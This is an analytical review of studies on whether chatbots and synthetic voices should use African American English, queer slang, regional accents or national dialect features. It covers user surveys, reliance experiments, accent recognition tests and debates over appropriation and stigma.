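Mengesha and colleagues recount a case from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a school wrongly placed eleven Black children in special education because teachers' assessments and standardised tests did not reflect their command of English. In 1979 a federal court ruled that the school had violated federal law by failing to recognise the children's variety of English, and ordered the district to design teaching methods that took that variety's grammar and sounds into account. Mengesha and colleagues also cite later research that documents discrimination against AAE speakers in courtrooms, hospitals, housing and hiring. Harrington and colleagues cite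 scholarship that describes code-switching at work as a means of social survival, by which Black Americans try to counter stereotypes.

Someone with this experience may love AAE and still not want a chatbot to use it in their emails. An email goes out under the user's name, and the recipient, perhaps a landlord or a manager, won't know that software chose the words.

The professional assistant may help separate the two explanations, because it deals with work but only the user reads its replies. For this assistant, 35 people insisted on SAE, compared with 30 for the personal assistant and 72 for email, which has an outside reader. If work itself called for SAE, the difference between the two assistants should have been much larger. Respondents therefore seem to have cared more about who would see the result than about whether the topic was professional. Texts also have an outside reader,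 but usually a friend or relative. This argument is tentative, since respondents may have pictured the professional assistant in different ways.

This account fits customer service less well. Nobody will think less of a customer because the company's chatbot writes AAE. People may object to a company using their own variety to sell them something, or they may just want their refund and see no reason for the chatbot to use AAE. Sandoval and colleagues did not ask for reasons for each situation separately.

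The survey also asked in general when a chatbot's use of African American English could be dangerous, and listed possible concerns. Respondents most often ticked bias, misunderstanding and cultural misuse together, while fewer mentioned privacy. On a parallel question about benefits, they most often ticked everything from cultural representation to more personal conversations. Many of the same people must have seen both benefits and dangers.

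Bias is a realistic concern even if no human reads the conversation. Sandoval and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hofmann and others, which found that language models attach negative stereotypes to AAE, including in judgements about employability and criminality. A person who writes to a chatbot in AAE can't easily tell whether this biases its responses against them, even if the reply is friendly and in AAE.

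### Imitation and mockery

Non-Black Americans have long imitated AAE, and Sandoval and colleagues cite research showing that some of what looks like AAE on social media is imitation or mockery. Such imitation often gets the grammar wrong. For example, "she be working right now" breaks a rule that AAE speakers follow, because it uses the habitual *be* as a substitute for *is*. Language models learn from text on the internet and could pick up the imitation along with real AAE.

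To find out how convincing models are, the researchers recruited a separate group of 228 Black Americans, who gave 8,654 judgements on 1,357 pieces of text. Each piece began with real words from transcribed interviews with Black Americans, AAE posts on X or, for comparison, radio interviews in SAE. It then continued with either the person's own words or text generated by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. Without knowing which they were reading, the annotators rated their agreement with six statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These included statements that the continuation contained AAE features, that it sounded like something a Black American would say, that it was like someone mocking AAE, and that they would be offended if a chatbot said it.

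Sandoval and colleagues report that annotators generally found the models' AAE about as authentic as the human text and neither mocking nor offensive. However, annotators rated one model's imitation of posts on X slightly mocking.

The ratings for AAE features are odder. In the interviews, the real continuations averaged 0.18, barely above neutral, while those by GPT-4o mini averaged 1.18. The model's text seemed to contain far more AAE than the speech of Black Americans, as often happened in the study. Part of the reason is probably that people don't use a distinctive feature in every sentence, and may use fewer with an interviewer they don't know. Transcripts also leave out pronunciation, which is much of what listeners recognise as AAE. The model had been told to write AAE, so a sentence without visible AAE would look like a failure to comply.

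Extra dialect features are not necessarily wrong, and the annotators in this study apparently did not mind them much. But these annotators read only brief continuations, and over a long conversation the same density of features could become tiresome or start to look like a caricature.

The researchers also gave the models two to five samples of real AAE with each instruction, after earlier attempts without good examples had gone less well. Such samples would often be missing in practice, and a chatbot that switches to AAE after detecting it in one short message has much less text to work from. The models also wrote as an interview guest or as the person who had written the post. Annotators could reasonably accept a sentence as something a Black American might say and still object to a bank's chatbot saying it in its own voice. The question about being offended by a chatbot partly addresses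 this, but annotators answered it about fragments of other people's stories, not replies to themselves.

Good imitation does not remove the reluctance that the survey found, but it makes poor quality a less likely explanation, at least for AAE and for models that have examples to follow. A more informative test would first show people convincing AAE from a chatbot and then ask them about emails and customer service. It would also help to vary the amount of AAE, since the survey respondents could choose AAE or SAE but could not ask for a light version. Going by the interview ratings, many readers might think that a chatbot hardly used AAE at all if it used only as much as the interviewees did.

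## Advice given in African American English or queer slang

Sandoval and colleagues surveyed Black Americans about when they would want a chatbot to use AAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) gave AAE speakers suggestions in AAE and counted how often they accepted them. They ran the same experiment with LGBTQ+ Americans and queer slang, a sociolect that differs from SAE mainly in its words and phrases, such as *slay* and *throwing shade*. They expected both groups to accept more suggestions from a system that used their own sociolect than from one that used SAE, and to like and trust it more. They compared the two systems on six measures in each group, and only one of the twelve comparisons came out as predicted.

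### Two videos and twenty questions

The researchers recruited adults living in the US through Prolific. Participants in the AAE version had to identify as Black American, and those in the queer slang version as LGBTQ+. Both groups also had to report that they understood the sociolect, used it frequently and might say things like "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak". Of 1,007 people, 985 met these conditions, 498 in the AAE version and 487 in the queer slang version. That pass rate is very high for a test of frequent use, and some people may have exaggerated to get in, since the consent form had already said the study was looking for speakers of the sociolects or members of their communities.

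Each participant watched two videos of under a minute, one of people passing a basketball and one of a card trick. After each video came ten questions about details that are hard to notice, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An "agent" offered a suggestion for every question. One agent used SAE and the other used the participant's sociolect, and the researchers varied which came first. Both agents were scripts that the researchers had prepared in advance with the help of language models. The suggestions broke off just before the answer, as in these examples:

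| Participants | SAE agent | Sociolect agent |
|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | Of course, I'm fairly certain it's… | Fa sho, kinda certain it's… |
| AAE speakers | Hello there, I'm somewhat confident it's… | Yo, I'm kinda sure it be… |
| Queer slang speakers | Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's… | Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's… |
| Queer slang speakers | Yes, indeed! I believe it's… | Yasss queen! I believe it's… |

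Participants then either accepted the agent's answer without seeing it or worked the question out themselves. According to the instructions, they would gain points for accepting a correct answer, lose points for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for working it out themselves, whatever their answer, though nobody actually kept score. Under these rules, only accepting could earn points, which may be why participants accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either agent.

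Because the answers were missing, participants could judge the agent only by how it expressed itself. This isolates the effect of language well, but real users can usually see the advice and judge whether it is plausible, so language would probably matter less to them.

### Small differences in reliance, a clear one in preference

After each video, participants rated the agent on several scales. At the end, they chose their preferred agent and explained why. "Social presence" here means a sense of human warmth and sociability, and the numbers in brackets are effect sizes.

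| Measure | AAE speakers (399) | Queer slang speakers (406) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, SAE / sociolect | 72.0% / 68.4% (0.12) | 71.2% / 68.7% (0.08, not significant) |
| Trust | Higher for SAE (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for SAE (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Higher for AAE (0.22) | Higher for slang (0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher for slang (0.23) |
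| Preferred the SAE agent | 70% (0.44) | 50% (not significant) |

The difference in reliance among AAE speakers was small, about one suggestion in 28, and it is the least certain of the significant results. Its p value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, was 0.03. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but a dozen comparisons can easily produce one such result by chance. The differences in trust, satisfaction and frustration were also small, but their p values were below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

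Basoah and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the SAE agent, but in their results section they describe the difference for queer slang speakers as not significant (p = 0.09). The results also don't show that the two groups differ in how much they rely on their sociolect. The gap was 3.5 percentage points in one group and 2.5 in the other, and a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

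The groups clearly did differ in preference. Among AAE speakers, 70% chose the SAE agent, while queer slang speakers split almost exactly in half. (The effect size of 0.44 measures the distance from an even split, so it isn't directly comparable with the others in the table.)

Queer slang speakers split evenly between the two agents, but at least some of them had real preferences, in opposite directions. They accepted 73% of the suggestions from the agent they preferred and 67% from the other, a gap we wouldn't expect if they had all picked at random. AAE speakers showed the same gap of about six points.

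On average, queer slang speakers found the slang agent both warmer and more frustrating. These averages could mean that some speakers enjoyed it while others were annoyed, or that the same people felt both.

### The wording of the suggestions

AAE speakers may have disliked these particular sentences rather than AAE from a machine. The researchers gave GPT-4 examples of AAE and had it translate the SAE suggestions. They then showed the translations to Prolific users of any background and kept those that at least four out of five people identified as AAE. This favours phrases that outsiders easily recognise, which AAE speakers may or may not use. Half of the ten phrases they kept begin with *Fa sho*. One of the others, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be…", introduced the answer to the question about the watch. Habitual *be* marks things that happen regularly, and the colour of a watch in one video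 doesn't, so this looks like a mistake people make when they imitate AAE. Language models seem to have this kind of trouble more generally. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models could use the main features of AAE but struggled with how often and in which contexts speakers use them.

The AAE translations also sometimes made the agent sound less confident. "Fairly certain" became "kinda certain", and a person deciding whether to accept an unseen answer has good reason to favour the agent that is fairly certain, whatever its dialect. The AAE agent used the dialect throughout, whereas the queer slang suggestions changed only the greeting, to *Hi diva*, and left the rest in SAE, including the hedges. These differences could account for much of the contrast between the two groups of speakers, and Basoah and colleagues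 note that they did not design the experiment to compare the two sociolects.

The queer slang also came from a narrow source. GPT-4 wrote the greetings by imitating RuPaul, Trixie and Katya, and T.S. Madison, so they draw heavily on drag slang, which many queer people don't use.

The numerical results include only participants who said that the sociolect agent "definitely" used the sociolect and that the SAE agent did "not at all". This removed 99 AAE speakers and 81 queer slang speakers. The filter is sensible because people can't react to AAE they haven't noticed. But it may also have excluded people who ticked "sometimes" because they found the AAE only half convincing, or so natural that it barely stood out. The effects in the full group may well be smaller.

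A quiz about a video also calls for a quick, correct fact, unlike texting, where Sandoval and colleagues' respondents were most open to AAE. And about 70% of the AAE speakers in the results had or were pursuing a bachelor's degree or higher. People who need SAE for study or work may be more likely to want it from a machine, so the preference for SAE could be weaker among AAE speakers in general.

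### What participants wrote about the agents

Nearly a third of the queer slang speakers (156 of 487) wrote something positive about how the slang agent made them feel. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" AAE speakers were less enthusiastic, but 44 of the 498 found the AAE agent relatable. One felt closer to it and had never seen an AI use AAE before, and another wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking".

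Others thought the agents sounded like imitations. One AAE speaker compared the AAE agent to a prank, and one queer participant said the slang agent sounded like "a straight person attempting to write a gay person speaking". Many also thought the slang agent used too much slang (34 comments), since even people who use queer slang don't use it constantly.

Some participants commented on how an AI should sound. A queer participant did not need an AI to sound human, and an AAE speaker thought the SAE agent sounded normal, "like an actual AI". Another AAE speaker thought the SAE agent sounded intelligent, but that the AAE agent seemed not to know "how to speak proper English".

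Basoah and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers preferred SAE mainly because the model could not use AAE naturally or respectfully. The comments offer limited support for this. AAE speakers most often described the SAE agent as easy to understand (78 comments), formal (58) and reliable (27). They less often described the AAE agent as unnatural (17), unserious (13) or disrespectful (7). Queer slang speakers complained of disrespect more often (26), although as a group they did not reject the slang agent.

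In their comments, most AAE speakers who explained why they chose the SAE agent praised it rather than objecting to the AAE agent. A short comment may not include all of a person's reasons, though, and someone who felt mocked by the AAE agent might write only that the SAE agent sounded more professional.

### Who may use a sociolect

Better output would not necessarily resolve the complaint of disrespect, so it deserves attention even if few participants made it. One AAE speaker disliked AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Basoah and colleagues explain this reaction by noting that people normally use a sociolect because they identify with the group that speaks it. A language model can't belong to that group, so some speakers feel that its use of AAE intrudes on a Black cultural space, even when its grammar is good.

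*Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports this objection in more detail, from interviews with 13 Black Americans. Each participant spent three minutes writing down some gossip as if texting a best friend, and ChatGPT then continued the story in the same style. One, a graduate student, said the result reminded her of Black characters in films from the 1970s. She was uncomfortable with ChatGPT repeating "what my community uses", because she couldn't identify with it and felt it was making assumptions about her. But she would be comfortable with a system whose creator or consultants came from her community. She also thought an AI should perhaps reply in AAE where necessary, as long as it avoided stereotypes. Two other participants wanted more AAE.

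Nearly all of the interviewees were under 35, and the researchers found them through the lead author's social media, group chats and university channels. The interviews help explain the objection but can't show how common it is.

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that companies can turn a marginalised community's language into a product without giving the community credit or a share of the benefit. Their example is "Gen Z Translator", a ChatGPT extension that frequently produces AAE but labels it as Gen Z slang. Its users may never learn that many of the expressions came from Black communities.

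Public controversies have centered on the same issue. In January 2025, Meta deleted several AI profiles, including Liv, a fictional Black queer mother. Futurism's *Fake Friends* reports that when the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its makers, it replied that the team had "zero black creators". A chatbot's claims about who built it are unreliable, so this reply is poor evidence about Meta's team. Meta attributed the deletion to a bug that had prevented people from blocking the profiles, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026, critics accused the company Nuance Labs of digital blackface over Emma, an avatar with the expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman.

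If it matters who built a system, people should react differently to the same AAE when they know that the developers are Black. Basoah and colleagues did not tell participants who had built the agents. They could repeat the quiz with identical sentences and vary only this information. Systems that make such a test realistic now exist. *Aisha* (Diallo, 2026) describes one, a chatbot of the same name from the organisation Onyx Impact that was trained on Black sources.

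Ownership is harder to apply to queer slang because many of the terms collected in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, originated in AAE, often among Black gay and trans people and in ballroom, a scene built around drag and dance competitions. A white gay man may enjoy hearing a chatbot say "Yasss queen", a phrase that some Black queer people may feel others took from them. The experiment can't show how people who speak both sociolects would compare them, because each participant could take part in only one version.

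Basoah and colleagues also suggest that the groups differed because people acquire the two sociolects differently. Many speakers learn AAE at home as their first language, whereas most queer people learn queer slang later in life. It seems plausible that people would feel more protective of the language their family speaks, though the experiment did not test this.

### Should designers follow the preference?

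If most AAE speakers do prefer SAE from a machine, one view is that designers should respect that preference and do nothing more. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to the speakers of a variety to say whether they want a model to answer in it. AAE speakers have usually thought about when to use AAE, and how it may hurt them, for much longer than any designer has. A developer who gives them AAE anyway, on the theory that they would want it in a fairer society, is treating them as if they didn't know what they want, and AAE speakers already get plenty of that condescension.

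Users can also prefer SAE without having a low opinion of AAE. The graduate student who didn't want ChatGPT to repeat her community's language was being protective of it. Similarly, Swiss German speakers were lukewarm about chatbots that write in their dialects, even though those dialects have high prestige.

One argument for the opposing view is that people adapt what they want to what they have learned to expect. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives this as one reason why preferences are a poor guide to what people really want or deserve, and says that an AI that follows them may act on entrenched discrimination. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), feminist scholars and scholars of race have made similar arguments about preferences concerning work, obedience and self-advocacy. The participant who thought that the AAE agent couldn't speak "proper English"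 presumably learned to rank AAE below other kinds of English. One person Basoah and colleagues interviewed said that constant pressure to conform makes Black people feel that they speak incorrectly.

This argument holds even if everyone chooses sensibly. As long as other people penalise AAE, SAE may be the prudent choice for each individual. But if all chatbots therefore write only SAE, AAE will be missing from a growing share of what people read. It will keep sounding out of place there, which gives the next user a reason to choose SAE too. Smith and colleagues add that people tend to trust computers too much, which could make SAE seem even more correct. Another interviewee worried that children who use AI "might think this is the only way that you're supposed to speak".

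Current chatbots also treat varieties of English differently. Kou and colleagues measured how far replies change with the user's variety, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (replies differ as much as the users' messages do). Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAE but between about 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling. Users who write *colour* sometimes get British spelling back without asking, and nobody seems to think they should have to justify receiving it.

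The participants' comments don't show how much stigma contributes to the preference for SAE. Only eight called the AAE agent's English improper, but participants who used the word "professional" might have been expressing a learned ranking of dialects or just a reasonable view of what a quiz requires. Letting people use a good AAE chatbot for several months would be more informative. Their preference for SAE should weaken as they get used to the chatbot if it comes from having learned that AAE doesn't belong in technology, but much less if they think that a machine has no right to use AAE or that SAE suits the task better.

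Even if stigma shapes the preference for SAE, it doesn't follow that designers should override it. The user would get replies she didn't want, and a prejudiced landlord who received an email in AAE would probably hold it against her. Still, developers shouldn't treat a majority for SAE as a reason to drop AAE. About 120 of the 399 AAE speakers in the results chose the AAE agent, even though its AAE was clumsy. Smith and colleagues consider it a harm when speakers want replies in their own variety and can't get them.

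They do not think a general-purpose chatbot has a single correct way to behave. Defaulting to SAE reinforces the existing hierarchy, and automatically imitating a user's dialect risks stereotyping and appropriation. They mainly object that a few companies currently make this decision for everyone, and they want the communities concerned to have more control and ownership. People who take preferences at face value could agree to that, since a community that runs its own chatbot can have it answer in SAE.

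## Written dialect compared with a spoken accent

Basoah and colleagues' participants read the AAE agent's suggestions rather than hearing them. AAE is mainly spoken, so written replies are an unusual form for it. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had AAE speakers judge both written and spoken chatbot replies. The raters preferred SAE in writing and gave heavier dialect lower ratings. When they heard the replies, they preferred an African American voice to a standard one, but liked that voice best when the wording was SAE.

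### One reply at three strengths

The researchers started with 100 short conversations written by a language model, 20 each for customer service, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. They had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) rewrite the chatbot's side in AAE without changing the content. They used rewriting because a model that writes in AAE from scratch may also change what it tells people.

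The instructions set three strengths. Low meant some AAE but close to SAE, and medium meant a mixture. High meant AAE so heavy that people unfamiliar with it would find it difficult to understand. In one conversation, a student is struggling with maths, and the original chatbot asks, "Where are you having trouble?" The models turned this question into the following:

| Strength | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
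|---|---|---|---|
| Low | What part you strugglin' with? | …tell me what part's givin' you the most trouble. | Where exactly are you gettin' stuck in math? |
| Medium | What part you stuck on? | …where you gettin' stuck at. | Where exactly you gettin' stuck in math? |
| High | Where it messin' you up at? | Which part got you trippin? | Where's da trouble spot at? |

Twelve university students who speak AAE in daily life compared the rewritten conversations with the originals and rated the chatbot on five-point scales. They rated how trustworthy, caring and offensive it was, how similar to themselves it seemed, and whether they would want a chatbot in a role such as doctor to talk to them this way.

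SAE got the best ratings. Light AAE came closest, and ratings fell as the dialect grew heavier. The raters still found light and medium AAE fairly warm and trustworthy, and on average they considered none of the versions offensive. But they were roughly neutral about whether a chatbot in that role should talk this way, and for heavy AAE those ratings fell below neutral.

The raters also disagreed a great deal. Before showing them any examples, the researchers asked whether they liked the idea of chatbots using AAE, and supporters and opponents later gave very different ratings. With only twelve raters, a few more supporters or opponents could have moved the averages considerably. Finch and colleagues suggest making AAE an optional setting, which was also a popular choice among Sandoval and colleagues' respondents.

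Poor quality probably explains part of the fall for heavy AAE. The raters thought the heavy versions preserved the meaning less well and were less grammatical, even by the rules of AAE. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged Black woman, but according to the raters' comments, most sounded like a young Black man.

The rewriting also changed the chatbot's manner. In one conversation, a woman asks a motel about her husband's reservation. In the original, the receptionist apologizes and calls her "ma'am". The AAE version omits the apology, and in the next reply the receptionist calls her "baby girl". Many people would object to a receptionist saying that in any dialect. AAE speakers can be formal too, so a fairer test would have kept the "ma'am".

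The users in the published examples write SAE throughout, so the raters saw a chatbot answer SAE in AAE, which is nearly the opposite of adapting to the user. The raters might have been more favourable if the users had written in AAE first, since automatic detection was popular for text messages in Sandoval and colleagues' survey. The raters were also reading other people's conversations rather than having their own.

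### The same kind of reply read aloud

For the spoken chatbots, Finch and colleagues used F5, a speech synthesis model that can imitate a voice from a short recording. They took the African American voice from a collection of regional African American speech and the standard voice from a collection of audiobook readings. Eight people rated the results.

The African American voice did best when it read the original SAE wording. With light AAE wording, it also beat the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the rater and overall preference. The study's abstract credits both the voice and the AAE elements, but since the voice did best without AAE wording, the accent probably accounts for most of the improvement. The raters' view of wording hardly changed between text and speech, but speech made it possible to adapt the accent as well.

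This result is encouraging but tentative. Each voice came from a single recording, so eight people may have preferred one woman's voice to one audiobook reader's, rather than one accent to another. Someone chatting in an interview may also sound warmer than someone reading a book aloud, whatever their accent. Recording several speakers of each variety in the same way would help separate the effect of accent from that of personality.

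Speech synthesis may also have held back the heavier versions. Finch and colleagues point to its limits in producing African American speech. A synthesiser has to infer the pronunciation of spellings such as *whatchu* and *wit*, and can get them wrong even if a human speaker would find the sentence easy to say.

### Why an accent may be more welcome than respelled words

A voice can convey an accent without changing the words, but text can only suggest one by changing the spelling, which easily looks like caricature. In its heavy version of the maths conversation, Llama tells the student to *figger out* which operation to use. Most British people pronounce "figure" that way, but nobody transcribing a British maths teacher would respell it. The respelling adds almost no information about the sound and makes the speaker look uneducated. Comic writers have long used the same device to ridicule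 Black characters, so a Black reader may recognise it immediately.

When people respell words in their own texts, they decide which words to respell and who will read them, whereas a chatbot makes these choices for a stranger. Still, a spelling like *gettin'* is hardly offensive.

Standard writing can also seem to come from nobody in particular, which isn't possible for a voice. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), listeners readily assign a race, gender and region to synthetic voices, and judge their credibility and warmth accordingly. In *The Sound of Silencing* (2026), Ross, Markl and colleagues asked the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs for voices that sounded, for example, "kind" or "educated", without mentioning race, gender or accent. Sixty listeners from the US and Canada heard one-second clips. For 28 of the 30 voices, most of those who heard the voice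 thought it was white, and 27 voices sounded mainly American or British. All three "educated" voices sounded British.

A Black user who prefers Standard American English to African American English in written replies could consistently want spoken replies in a voice that sounds Black. Text in Standard American English seems to have no speaker, but the alternative to a voice that sounds Black is often one that sounds white.

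*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-speech (TTS) voice that IBM researchers built. The voice reads standard English with an African American woman's pronunciation and intonation, and is the kind that did best in Finch and colleagues' study. Seventeen Black employees of an IT company helped choose the voice actor. They wanted clear, expressive speech and strongly opposed stereotyped dialect, and one said, "So give us representation, but don't give us too much representation."

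Ten Black employees who heard the finished voice all agreed that it was distinctively African American. But a broader group of 300 people in the US attributed it to a white speaker in 62% of their ratings and to a Black speaker in only 27%. The employees thought outsiders had not recognized the voice as African American because outsiders expected Black speakers to use slang and make grammatical mistakes.

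That explanation is plausible, but the ten employees came from the groups that had helped choose the actor, so they already knew what the voice was supposed to be. The synthesiser may also have weakened the accent, because the researchers trained it on 60 hours of speech from four non-Black speakers and only five and a half hours from the actor. One employee said that the developers "took a little bit of her Black away". Stereotypes about wording also can't easily explain why the share of ratings that identified a Black speaker ranged from 11% to 84% between sentences, since all the sentences were in SAE.

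If Black listeners do recognise such a voice more reliably than other listeners do, it has an advantage over written AAE. Users can then feel that a system sounds like their community without its voice attracting the prejudice that AAE grammar often does. This protection would be incomplete, because some listeners who were not Black did recognise the accent.

### Synthetic accents that miss their speakers

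A synthetic voice can still get an accent wrong. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested English voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify in *It's not a representation of me*. In one survey, 250 people heard voices that the companies had labelled with the listener's own accent. Without knowing this, the listeners picked the accent they heard from five options. The table gives the share whose choice matched the company's label.

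| Company's label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners usually took the mislabelled voices for American or British ones. Ratings of how natural and intelligible the voices were did not differ significantly between accents, so a company that checked only these qualities would miss that Indian listeners don't recognise the accent of its "Indian" voice as their own.

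Copies of real speakers' voices did better. A separate group of 250 people compared recordings with copies made by the same two services and rated how accurately the copies reproduced the accent. ElevenLabs averaged 78.5% and Speechify 69%. These tests used the 2024 versions of the services, and newer voices may be more accurate.

Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people, recruited through personal and professional networks and participants' own contacts. One participant with an Indian accent had tried an assistant's only Indian voice. To them, it sounded "extremely typical" of how Indians speak but nothing like their own speech. It sometimes felt like mockery, and they went back to the default voice. The problem resembles the one with Bavarian but is much larger in scale, because a single accent is supposed to represent well over a billion people.

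Others wanted local voices for practical reasons. A participant with an African accent said that most people in their country struggle to understand the accents AI systems offer. Dialect speakers in Germany rarely have this problem with Standard German. Where the standard accent is foreign and hard to follow, adapting a system's output can matter as much as making sure it understands the user.

The interviewees also heard copies of their own voices. Speechify's copies often weakened the speaker's accent, and several people complained. But some who could imagine using a copy for a work presentation liked how polished and "accent-diluted" Speechify's version sounded. So people can prefer a more standard accent for a professional audience, even in a copy of their own voice.

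People who rely on a device to speak for them have more at stake. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 such people in eight countries and interviewed six. Most respondents thought their current voice worked adequately, but those born outside the US rated it lower for how well it matched their identity. Tobias Weinberg, who lost his speech at fifteen, grew up in Argentina, where his device offered only Mexican or European Spanish, and he felt like an outsider among his friends. More than ten years later, he heard an AI-generated voice that reflected his Argentine background and felt unexpectedly happy. A later software update made the accent unreliable, and it sometimes shifted mid-sentence.

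We can't tell from his experience how common this wish is, but people plausibly care more about the accent of a voice that speaks *as* them than of one that speaks *to* them. An email also represents its writer, and most of the Black Americans surveyed wanted SAE for email. However, an email usually has one reader, while a person's voice has to suit friends and family as well as employers.

### Robots and assistants with regional voices

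Experiments with robots have produced conflicting results. In the Berlin experiment, the average trust rating was 4.7 out of 7 for Standard German and 4.6 for dialect, a *d* of only about 0.1. People who spoke the dialect well trusted the dialect robot more, but proficiency explained only about 7% of the variation in trust, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, gender, years in Berlin and type of device.

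*Ick bin een Berlina* also reviews earlier work, some of which favours the standard. In a 2020 study by Torre and Le Maguer, 37% of participants wanted a robot to speak Standard Southern British English, and only about 4% wanted it to have their own accent. Andrist and colleagues (2015) found that Arabic speakers followed a robot's suggestions more often when it spoke standard Arabic. A robot that spoke a dialect was more persuasive when it was both knowledgeable and eloquent.

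Dialect did better in other experiments. A robot in Norwegian hospitals was more welcome when it spoke the local Trøndersk dialect, which has pleasant associations, and people in Switzerland responded well to a care robot that spoke dialect. This suggests that dialect suits jobs where comfort matters and the standard suits jobs that call for authority. However, in a 2020 experiment by Lugrin and colleagues, participants rated a robot as more competent when it spoke Franconian, especially if they often spoke dialect themselves. The dialect's prestige and the listener's own speech evidently matter as well as the robot's job, and nobody seems to have varied all three in one experiment.

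Mistakes in the hotel robot's synthetic voice may have put Franconian speakers off, which could also explain some of the conflict. But the listening tests in *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) suggest that familiarity can help. Listeners did not rate real recordings in their own accent as more natural, but they did rate their own accent as more natural once the researchers included synthetic speech. Those tests covered accents of English, for which synthesisers have far more training data than for Franconian.

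Most of these studies used short encounters. Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, observed longer ones. Thirty-three teachers worked in groups of three with a voice assistant called Phoenix on tasks such as ranking items that would help them survive a shipwreck. Phoenix had a British, Indian or African American accent. The language model received no information about the accent, so the accent couldn't influence its wording.

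In a survey afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in how competent, polite or distinctive they found Phoenix. But teachers seemed to use the British voice mostly as a tool, consulting it when they needed something, and to treat the Indian and African American voices more like members of the group.

The accent may not be the cause, because a different researcher supervised the groups for each accent and could have influenced how they treated Phoenix. Technical trouble also silenced the assistant in two groups, so only six teachers heard the African American voice. Twenty-four of the 33 teachers were white and one was African American, so the experiment mainly concerns how people react to someone else's accent, not whether they want to hear their own.

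## Which dialect features are accepted from an AI

Finch and colleagues varied how much AAE a chatbot used. But a dialect has many features, and people may welcome some from a machine and dislike others. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators about the grammar of nine national varieties of English, one feature at a time.

The team, from the Korean university KAIST and Amazon, was building DialectLLM, a system that rewrites American conversations between users and chatbots into Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Earlier systems gave the user and the chatbot the same dialect features. Oh and colleagues made two lists for each variety, one of features that users write and one of features that the chatbot should use in its replies.

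### Spelling, vocabulary and grammar

The researchers divide written dialect into three layers. The table shows what changes between American and Australian English in one of their examples, a message about a theatre poster and a takeaway meal.

| Layer | American | Australian |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | realized, color, theater | realised, colour, theatre |
| Vocabulary | takeout, gas station | takeaway, servo |
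| Grammar | different from; "Are you coming?" | different to; "Are youse coming?" (to several people) |

For grammar, they started from eWAVE, an online atlas in which linguists have recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. The atlas includes forms that hardly anyone uses now. An earlier system based on it gave an Irish user the words "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic.

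The atlas doesn't cover spelling or vocabulary, so the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 search the web for candidate features, which people then checked. Even spelling needed checking, because models wrote *organise* for Canadians, who write *colour* but *organize*, and gave British spellings to Filipinos, who use American ones.

### Two questions about each feature

For each grammatical feature, annotators compared a standard American sentence with a version that contained the feature. They first rated the feature's use in their country as 1 if nobody uses it, 2 if it is rare or old-fashioned, 3 if it is common in casual speech but optional, and 4 if the sentence would sound unnatural without it. They then answered yes or no to whether a model should itself use the feature.

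The filler word *like*, as in "I am, like, really tired", shows why the second question was needed. All the annotators rated it a 3, but they all said a model shouldn't use it.

However, Americans also say *like* often, and those who do presumably don't want it in a chatbot's recipe either. This rejection therefore has more to do with register than with dialect. *Like* belongs to relaxed speech, and a chatbot's reply is usually written.

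Annotators rejected up to 90% of the atlas's grammatical features for use in model replies, depending on the variety. That figure includes both features people use but don't want from a machine and features they hardly use at all.

The Indian annotators' ratings of everyday usage matched the atlas for only 18% of features, so they probably rejected some features because they disagreed with the atlas about what Indian English is like. The Australian annotators' ratings matched it for 42% of features in everyday usage, but for only 2% when they rated what a model should use. For the Scottish annotators, the match fell only from 27% to 25%. They would apparently let a model use most of the features that they and the atlas agreed on, whereas the Australian annotators rejected nearly all of theirs.

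A different linguist made the lists for each of American, Australian, British and Canadian English, so "in Australia" here refers to one person. Each linguist specialised in writing appropriate language for AI models, and people in that job may have firmer views than most about how a chatbot should write.

The other five varieties had three annotators each, and the majority decided. The researchers chose people from different backgrounds, such as Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators for Nigeria. All three annotators agreed on whether a feature exists in their variety 82% of the time, but the researchers don't report how often the annotators agreed on whether a model should use it.

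DialectLLM kept local spelling and vocabulary in the chatbot's replies, but the annotators did not answer the yes-or-no question about them. They rated only how common each word or spelling was, and the instructions already defined a rating of 2 as something a model should understand but not use, and a 4 as something the locale requires. So the contrast between accepted words and rejected grammar comes partly from how the researchers set up the task.

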